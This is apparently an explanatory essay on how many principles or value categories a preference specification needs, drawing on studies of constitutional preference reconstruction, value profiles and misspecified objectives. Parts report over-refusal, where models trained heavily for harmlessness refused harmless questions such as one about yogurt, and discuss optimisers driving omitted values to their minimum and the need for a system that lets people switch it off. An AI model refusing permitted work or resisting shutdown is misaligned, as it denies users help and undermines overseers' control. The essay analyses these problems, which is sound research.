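In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) varied the number of principles on real preferences from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models' responses. They used six language models on each dataset. A model applied each principle separately, and they took a majority vote. With their improved principles, accuracy rose little after the first 20 to 30, and on Chatbot Arena it fell beyond that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

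They chose 30 principles on this basis. They don't specify whether the accuracies came from training or test pairs. If they used test pairs, the same pairs helped choose the number of principles, and the final scores will be slightly too high. The fall on Chatbot Arena may also depend on giving every principle an equal vote. Giving the weaker principles smaller weights would limit the fall.

Their comparison of training and test accuracy shows overfitting more directly. The figures below are for 30 principles from the original method, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and model.

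| How the principles become a decision | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole list | 66.4% | 64.5% | 1.9 points |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 8.8 points |

Clifford and colleagues had selected the principles to maximize the majority vote's accuracy on the training pairs, so the majority vote was bound to suffer more from principles that fit those pairs by chance. The language model's own judgment doesn't depend on the training pairs, which probably also keeps its score steady. In terms of bias and variance, that judgment acts like shrinkage towards what the model would have decided anyway.

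The worst overfitting came from narrow principles. In one AlpacaEval run, half of the 30 principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. On average, the principles were right 88 percent of the time on the training pairs but 59 percent on the test pairs. A 10 percent rule would remove such narrow principles, but Clifford and colleagues' selection procedure doesn't have one.

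Clifford and colleagues' comparison of methods doesn't include a model without a list of principles, but Findeis and colleagues' AlpacaEval results give a rough substitute. Their default annotator, which had no list, agreed with 34 percent of the 324 flipped choices, and so with about 66 percent of the originals. With 30 principles, GPT-4o scored 64 percent on Clifford and colleagues' 128 test pairs. There is no sign that the principles helped, though the test pairs differ and the 64 percent score has a standard error of about 4 points.

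### Counting features without a language model as judge

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a judge that fills in details. It trains a program called a sparse autoencoder to describe how the two responses in a pair differ. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature, for example "uses emojis", but the prediction comes from a weighted sum of the features. The scheme is therefore numerical, with categories that come from a machine.

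On average across seven datasets, the features achieved 67 percent of a *reward model*'s improvement over guessing. A reward model is a language model trained to predict people's choices directly, without a readable list. Using more features, or making more of them active per pair, made the features more redundant and barely improved prediction. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts provide much of the information that predicts people's choices.

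The features also correspond to reasons that people give. For one dataset, Movva and colleagues had explanations written by the people who made the choices, and they hadn't used these explanations in training. About 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features picked at random.

These counts probably don't apply to a list of values, because many of the features concern style and the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. To find out how many principles a clinic's assistant needs, an author would have to repeat the exercise on judgments about confidentiality.

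The weights also differ between datasets. People on LMArena strongly disliked refusals, while those who judged another dataset, HH-RLHF, disliked responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. So the same category can be useful for both datasets but need opposite weights.

### General and specific wording

An author can add finer distinctions to a list without adding more principles. Clifford and colleagues' improved method, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and shows a language model examples where a mediocre principle succeeded and failed. The model then rewrites the principle, often by adding an exception. One rewritten principle is to prefer concrete details about features unless the user has asked for brevity. This single principle separates two kinds of request, much as splitting a category would.

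With ICAI+, the majority vote's test accuracy rose from 60.7 to 64.6 percent. The model that reads the whole list improved only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent, perhaps because it was already making many of the exceptions. In a separate comparison of ten-principle majority votes, rewritten principles did significantly better than principles that had only passed the filter, so the rewriting accounts for at least part of the gain.

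Kyrychenko and colleagues tested 185 principles one at a time. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, used each principle to pick the better response in 1,800 conversations. On average, its picks matched people's choices 57.8 percent of the time. Agreement was close to chance for some of the most specific principles, such as caution about medical advice, at 51.3 percent.

This doesn't mean that specific principles are bad. Suppose a principle about medical advice applies to 5 percent of conversations and is right about 80 percent of those, while the model in effect guesses on the rest. Its overall score would be

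$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 51.5\%$$

An author should score a narrow principle on cases where it applies, or compare the whole list with and without it.

The study also includes a principle that is close to a no-list baseline, because it is just an instruction to choose the better answer. In conversations where people wanted help, it matched 68.5 percent of their choices, more than any of the more specific principles that the researchers name. Where people wanted to avoid harm, the best principles were about human rights, harmony and personal safety, and each matched 61.6 percent of choices. Positively phrased principles had 27 percent higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively phrased ones, so a comparison of long and short lists should keep the phrasing similar.

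Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained one model on 58 principles from an early Anthropic constitution and another on 15 of them. They selected the 15 by looking for groups of principles that tended to favour the same responses and keeping stable ones that weren't redundant.

| Test | Before this training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
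| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list did about as well overall. Its 15 principles were also carefully selected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A third model trained on 15 principles picked at random would show how much the selection mattered. The tests measure safety and ability, so they don't show which list better predicts human judgments on unseen cases.

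Training on either list did not make the model follow the principles on it more closely overall. When another copy of Llama judged responses by each of the 58 principles, both trained models' responses beat the original model's only about 46 percent of the time on average. The trained models did best on specific principles about what to avoid and worst on abstract ones about benefiting humanity. The pattern was the reverse for predicting human choices, where principles about ethics and rights did best. An author may therefore need to word principles differently for predicting people's judgments than for training a model.

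### Which model applies the list

Unlike a numerical scheme, a list of principles can give different predictions when different models apply it. Clifford and colleagues had six models apply the same principles to the same pairs of responses. When two models both labelled a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72 percent of the time. Two runs of a single model agreed 80.5 percent of the time.

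The earlier formula for mislabelling implies that a split between equally common categories keeps about $2a-1$ of its possible improvement if two labellers agree on a share $a$ of cases and make independent errors at the same rate. That is 61 percent for repeated runs of one model and 44 percent across models. Repeated runs probably make some of the same errors, so the 61 percent figure is likely too high. Rewriting the principles hardly changed the agreement between models.

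Findeis and colleagues also gave a list generated by GPT-4o to other models. The list raised GPT-4o's agreement with flipped choices from 26 to 70 percent, Claude 3 Opus's from 24 to 59 percent, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 37 to 60 percent. Newer models may apply principles more consistently, but they may also judge better without a list, so an author should repeat both tests whenever the model changes.

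Models can also differ in how they handle conflicts between principles. "Protect confidences" and "prevent injury" conflict in the clinic's case A, and the list doesn't rank them. For each pair of principles, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) counts the conflicts and records how often the human choice agreed with each principle. The resulting table serves roughly the same purpose as weights in a numerical scheme. Reward models trained on the human choices reproduced people's priorities well, but language models trained with those reward models did not.

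An author could rank the principles in strict order of priority. Clifford and colleagues tried a version in which the applicable principle with the highest training accuracy decides each case. With the rewritten principles, this method was right on 62.5 percent of test pairs, slightly below the majority vote. A strict order cannot account for cases where several weaker considerations together outweigh a stronger one.

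### Describing people in a few sentences

A written description can also represent one person's values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings and had it write a short description of the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description. They used half of the people for training and the other half for testing, so both the people and the ratings in the test were new to the second model.

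Their baseline is a model trained the same way but without any information about the person. They calculate the share of useful information that a description keeps in the same way as completeness, using average log loss as the error and a prediction from the person's original ratings in place of the best possible prediction.

For example, if the loss is 1.00 without information, 0.90 with the person's original ratings and 0.93 with the description, the description keeps 70 percent of the improvement. The best descriptions kept more than 70 percent on all four of the large datasets. This ratio doesn't show how predictable people are, since it would also be 70 percent if the losses were 1.000, 0.990 and 0.993. The quality of the model that wrote the descriptions also mattered, as descriptions by two smaller models gave no significant improvement on DICES, a dataset about harmful conversations.

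Sorensen and colleagues then asked how many descriptions a whole population needs. They chose a small set from 100 candidates and assigned each person the description that best predicted some of that person's ratings. Two descriptions kept 60 percent of the useful information on DICES and 51 percent on OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions. Eight did about as well as giving each person their own. This clustering worked much less well on a hate speech dataset and on ValuePrism, which contains moral judgments, though it still kept at least 20 percent of the useful information.

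The method counts groups of people, and the description of one group can mention a dozen values, so its result for DICES doesn't show that two value categories are enough. For example, people who weigh the same ten values in two different ways would need two descriptions but ten categories.

ValuePrism is closer to a test of value categories, because each of its "raters" has a known value and there are about 4,000 distinct values. It was hard to cluster, which might mean that these values don't fit into a few groups. But Sorensen and colleagues caution that their method may have failed to find the best groups.

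### Asking people whether they agree with the principles

Asking people which principles they support would take less work than testing lists on held-out judgments, but their answers may not reflect considered views. Most people will agree that an AI system should be helpful or respect autonomy, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out. The wording may also affect the answer. More people might support "AI should be honest" than "AI should not deceive users", or the reverse, although the paper treats the two as equivalent.

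A survey in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with principles from a method that starts from people's stated reasons. When participants rated the principles one at a time, the two sets didn't differ significantly on six of seven measures. Factuality ranked tenth out of 20 in these ratings, even though it had been important when participants chose between whole lists. An author who shortens a list by cutting the lowest-rated principles could easily remove one that people care about when they see the whole list.

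## Checking the chosen scheme before using it as an objective

A held-out score measures how well a scheme predicts judgments on a collected set of cases. A system that uses the scheme as its objective looks for actions the scheme rates highly, and these may be unlike any of those cases. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about reward models: accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the language model being trained produces responses that differ from those in the benchmark. Better prediction may also fail to improve the system's performance. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), several methods differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on their reward models performed about equally well across 12 tasks.

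### Rare and grave considerations

A category that matters in 0.5 percent of cases can raise accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points. Accuracy measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the usual one-standard-error rule would remove the category even if it corrected every case where it matters.

Suppose five of the clinic's 1,000 selection cases involve a patient at risk of suicide. Adding a category for that risk prevents three mistakes on these cases but causes five on ordinary ones, perhaps because labellers sometimes apply it wrongly. *Scoring by stakes* weights each mistake by the harm it would do. The last column counts a mistake on a suicide-risk case as 50 ordinary mistakes.

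| Scheme | Wrong on 995 ordinary cases | Wrong on 5 suicide cases | Total | Total by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the category | 285 | 4 | 289 | 485 |
| With the category | 290 | 1 | 291 | 340 |

The author can work out where the choice changes instead of defending the exact number 50. The two schemes tie when a mistake about suicide counts as much as 5/3 ordinary mistakes, so anyone who thinks it is at least twice as bad should keep the category. Counting all mistakes equally is also a judgment about stakes, and very few people would defend it here.

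A bigger problem is that the result depends on three cases, so the weighted lead of 145 has a standard error of about 87. Researchers could fix this by deliberately collecting 200 cases that involve a risk of suicide. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 40,000 cases. They would then know each scheme's error on such cases to within about 3 points. They should report that error separately, or multiply it by 0.005 (the share of such cases in a random sample) when estimating overall error, because the extra cases make the risk look more common than it is.

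Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, avoid the exchange rate between mistakes. They describe two driving models trained to imitate people. One predicts slightly better on wide, empty roads and the other responds better to rare hazards. The first can have the better average score, although it is far more dangerous. They propose writing many separate requirements, each with its own cases, its own measure of error and a limit $\tau$ on that error. A model's overall score is then the probability that it breaks a randomly drawn requirement:

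$$P(\text{average error on the requirement's cases} > \tau)$$

Once a model meets a requirement, doing better on it gets no extra credit, so extra accuracy on empty roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. For the clinic, the limits might be 30 percent on ordinary cases and 25 percent on suicide cases. Both schemes meet the first limit, but only the one with the extra category meets the second.

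They also suggest holding out whole requirements to test whether a model that meets the known ones meets others. Their simplest guarantee concerns the average squared amount by which a model exceeds its limits, with errors and limits between 0 and 1. Under this guarantee, estimating the gap between known and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 cases. Fewer would often be enough, because the guarantee covers the worst case. The same people write the held-out requirements and the known ones, so this test can't reveal a danger that none of them thought of.

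### Attributes left out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what happens when a system optimises an objective that omits something people care about. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and their model makes these assumptions:

- People's utility rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses more of them.
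- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The objective rises with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions only $J$ of them, where $J$ is less than $L$.
- The system keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the system could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher. This happens even if the objective doesn't reward lowering the omitted attributes themselves.

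Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with 3 for each of the first two and 6 for each of the others, a total of 18. If the objective is the sum of the attributes it mentions, the site ends up as follows:

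| Attributes in the objective | Final value of each one mentioned | Final value of each one omitted | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | | 20.0 |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, every incomplete objective eventually leaves true utility lower than at the start, but the decline may not appear early. When they optimised ad revenue and engagement, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

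Leaving out the fourth attribute, the community's well-being, can improve predictions even though it makes the optimised outcome worse. Suppose the attribute hardly varies between the cases that people judged, with a variance of 0.01. Leaving it out adds about 0.01 to the squared error, but estimating its weight from 50 fitting cases with a noise variance of 1 would add about 0.02, so a test on held-out cases will tend to favour three categories. Under optimisation, the same omission loses 2.7 of the possible 20. This loss depends on how far a system can push the attribute, not on how much it varied in the cases people judged. An objective therefore needs categories for things that have barely varied so far because nobody had a reason to change them.

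Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, utility can fall below any level, but only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it can't, optimisation may even help. In one of Neth's examples, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ can't go below zero, $2^x + 2^y$ can't exceed 20, and true utility is $x + y$. Maximising happiness alone ends with a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each. The theorem also assumes there is no limit to how bad things can get, which Neth finds implausible.

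Neth replaces that assumption with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible world in which it reaches its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, optimising the objective must eventually make things worse than they are now. An author can ask of each category the selection rule removed whether things would be worse than today if it fell as low as it could, whatever else improved. Most people would probably say yes for patients' control over their own treatment, so that category belongs in the clinic's objective even if it adds nothing to the held-out score.

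More categories aren't always safer, though. A category can predict judgments because it describes a means to something people value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for a means leads a system to stay with the means and neglect the end. In Olivari and colleagues' survey, people minded disclosure less if the doctor had first called a specialist, so a category for such calls would improve prediction. If that category were part of the objective, it would reward the clinic's assistant for calling a specialist before every disclosure, even when the assistant had nothing to ask.

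Finer schemes also have more room for isolated mistakes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine a system that controls two railway switches:

| State | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

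The system's values match people's in three of the four states, yet optimising them causes the crash. It has been proved that if people consider no state perfect, optimising an objective that is wrong about a single state can produce the worst outcome. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so matching people's values in 99.9999 percent of them wouldn't rule this out.

The theorem shows that such an objective exists, but a fitted scheme may be nothing like it. A scheme with one weight for each train's turn, fitted to the first three states, would subtract 0.2 and 0.5 from 0.9 and value the crash at 0.2, which is too high but still the lowest of the four values. A scheme with a separate weight for each state could give the crash any value if it had no data on the crash. So each extra category in an objective needs either enough cases to determine its weight or a weight that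 the author sets by hand.

One can check the scheme directly by having the system optimise it in a simulation and asking people to judge the highest-rated actions. This can catch the kind of fault reported in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), where language models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave the refusals good scores, but a held-out reward model penalised them.

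Authors can also limit the optimisation itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system does no damage in their model if it holds constant the attributes its objective omits, and that people can reach the best possible state if they also keep revising which attributes the objective mentions. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and that people use incomplete objectives because they can't measure all of this. Neth more modestly suggests stopping the system when things seem to be getting worse, which works only if the system lets people switch it off. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as *quantilizers*, which pick from, say, the top 10 percent of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

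### Judgments that may be wrong

The category that gives criminals less protection than other people improved prediction of Moral Machine choices, and the improvement persisted with new participants. It is still doubtful whether a driverless car should use it. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this category as dehumanisation. Their scheme already had a separate weight for criminals, which they think covers the wish to punish and concern about consequences. To predict choices between criminals and animals, they also had to stop counting criminals as human.

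One view is that a specification should reproduce such judgments, because its authority to guide a system that affects everyone comes from what people think. An author who removes whatever seems prejudiced puts one person's values in place of everybody's. Held-out tests would then do little to check the author, who could dismiss any inconvenient result as a flaw in the judges.

The other view is that people's judgments are fallible evidence about how to act. Many of those who would save the dog probably also believe that the law should protect everyone's life equally. A specification can't follow both judgments, and supporters of the general one can give a reason for it. I find this view more convincing in the case of criminals, provided the author says openly which judgments the specification overrides and why.

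An author who takes this view should still keep the category while fitting the scheme. Suppose people rate saving an ordinary person over a dog at +3 and saving a criminal at +1, and a fifth of the people in the cases are criminals. If the author deletes the category first, the weight for all humans becomes

$$0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$$

and the low regard for criminals now reduces everyone's protection. If the author fits both weights and then removes the adjustment for criminals, everyone gets +3. The scheme that predicts judgments and the one that guides the system can thus differ in a single number, which other people can see and dispute.

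Testing on judgments made after reflection could make the decision less dependent on the author. For example, participants could first judge a set of dilemmas. Half of them would then read arguments on both sides and see a summary of how their own answers treated criminals, while the other half did something unrelated. Both groups would then judge new dilemmas. The second group is needed because people change some of their answers between sessions anyway. If the criminals category still predicts the second group's answers but no longer predicts those of the group that reflected, people seem to give it up once they notice it, and the author has a good reason to leave it out of the objective.

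Whoever chooses the arguments for such a test can influence the result, and participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Having people with opposing opinions write several versions of the materials would reduce the first problem, and a result that held across versions would be more convincing. Reflection also doesn't guarantee good judgment, as Kant's views on marriage show.

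### Schemes that verdicts can't distinguish

Two schemes can make the same predictions on every available case and still weigh values differently. Suppose the clinic's assistant promises confidentiality to every patient, so whenever it reveals a secret it also breaks a promise. People rate this at −2 on average. The cases determine only the sum of the two weights, so all three of these schemes fit equally well:

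| Scheme | Weight for breach of confidence | Weight for broken promise | Revealing a secret | Forgetting a promised reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| R | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

More cases of revealed secrets wouldn't help. Shrinking both weights towards the same parent would select Q, but for a reason unrelated to what people value. The difference matters once the assistant also sends reminders or handles secrets it never promised to keep.

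People's explanations may show which values they had in mind. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from people and ten language models on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. A language model had rewritten the posts so that the ten models couldn't recall the original discussions. To make a common list of values, the researchers extracted 3,783 expressions such as "emotional well-being of your brother", grouped them by meaning into 73 clusters, and had a language model and then five people clean up the clusters. Four of the five settled on the same 60 values.

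The models' verdicts were close to people's on dilemmas where people largely agreed, but the models' explanations drew on a narrower range of values at every level of agreement. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. The models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of the value mentions in their explanations, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent of the mentions in theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of mentions in the models' explanations and 5.5 percent in people's.

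Part of this gap may come from comparing many different commenters with repeated answers from the same few models. The explanation a person or model gives for a verdict also may not be its real cause. Explanations are therefore better for suggesting rival schemes than for choosing between them.

To choose between the rival schemes, authors need cases where the predictions differ. P, Q and R make different predictions about forgotten reminders. With a noise variance of 1, the average of 16 ratings has a standard error of 0.25, which is small enough to tell the three apart. For larger schemes, authors can again ask people only about new cases where the predictions differ, starting with the largest differences. These cases are unusual by design, so authors shouldn't use them to estimate overall accuracy.

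Zhang and colleagues used disagreement in a similar way to find faults in a written specification. They scored twelve language models' responses to each dilemma from 0 to 6 for how strongly each response favoured each of two values, and looked for dilemmas where the scores varied most. They then used three other runs of language models to judge whether five OpenAI models' responses followed OpenAI's specification. The judges found fault with all five responses in 9.7 percent of the dilemmas where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they disagreed least. Many of these failures came from principles that conflict or are unclear.

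A specification can also be too coarse to identify the best response. In 17.9 percent of a sample of dilemmas on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, all five responses passed, although the models had taken quite different approaches. A specification may be this coarse deliberately, if its authors wanted to leave the choice open. The judges also agreed with each other only about 70 percent of the time, so some of the passes and failures are probably mistakes.

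It is reasonable to treat two schemes as equally good if they give the same verdicts on every case anyone has thought of and the system will only face such cases. This is much less reasonable for a system that searches for new actions, since it may well find cases where the schemes differ. Even when authors check for such differences, they can only compare the rival schemes they have thought of.

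### Disagreement between people

A scheme fitted to majority verdicts treats a case that divides people 51 to 49 the same as one that divides them 99 to 1, so a system can't use it to decide when to ask before acting. It can also be consistently wrong about the same people. If 70 percent of people always put the family first and 30 percent always put confidentiality first, the majority verdict matches 70 percent of individual judgments but none of the second group's.

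Language models have a similar fault. Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found an act acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. Combining the answers of several models gave the closest match, with an average gap of 22 percentage points. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap was about 30 points, and even the best models often settled on a single answer. If people split 50 to 50, for example, a 30-point gap means the models split 80 to 20.

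Fitting a scheme to the full division of opinion, and scoring it by log loss, keeps the information about how divided people are. It doesn't show who the scheme gets wrong. For that, authors have to report error by group. In this invented example, group B makes up 10 percent of the people judging:

| Categories | Error for group A | Error for group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 31.2% |
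| 10 | 27% | 40% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 28% | 33% | 28.5% |

Overall error is slightly lower with 10 categories, but using 30 reduces group B's error by 7 points and raises group A's by only 1. This can happen when a distinction matters only to the smaller group. People in group B might care a lot about which relative hears a secret, while for everyone else that distinction only adds variance. An author who counts both groups equally, or who sets a limit of 35 percent on any group's error, would choose 30 categories.

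More categories won't help if the groups care about the same things but weigh them differently. To find out, the author can fit the 10-category scheme to group B alone, using enough of its members' judgments to keep the variance low. If the error for group B falls from 40 percent to about 30, the categories are adequate and the group needs its own weights. If the error stays near 40, the scheme probably lacks a distinction that the group makes, or the group's members disagree with each other.

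Small groups make these comparisons noisy. With 100 judgments from group B, an error of 40 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, and with 20 groups of that size, the scheme is likely to look bad for at least one by chance. Authors should therefore name the groups before seeing any scores and collect extra judgments from the smaller ones. They must also decide whose weights apply when a case involves both groups, such as a patient from group B whose wife belongs to group A. Error by group shows how much accuracy each group would lose under each answer, but authors have to justify their choice on other grounds.
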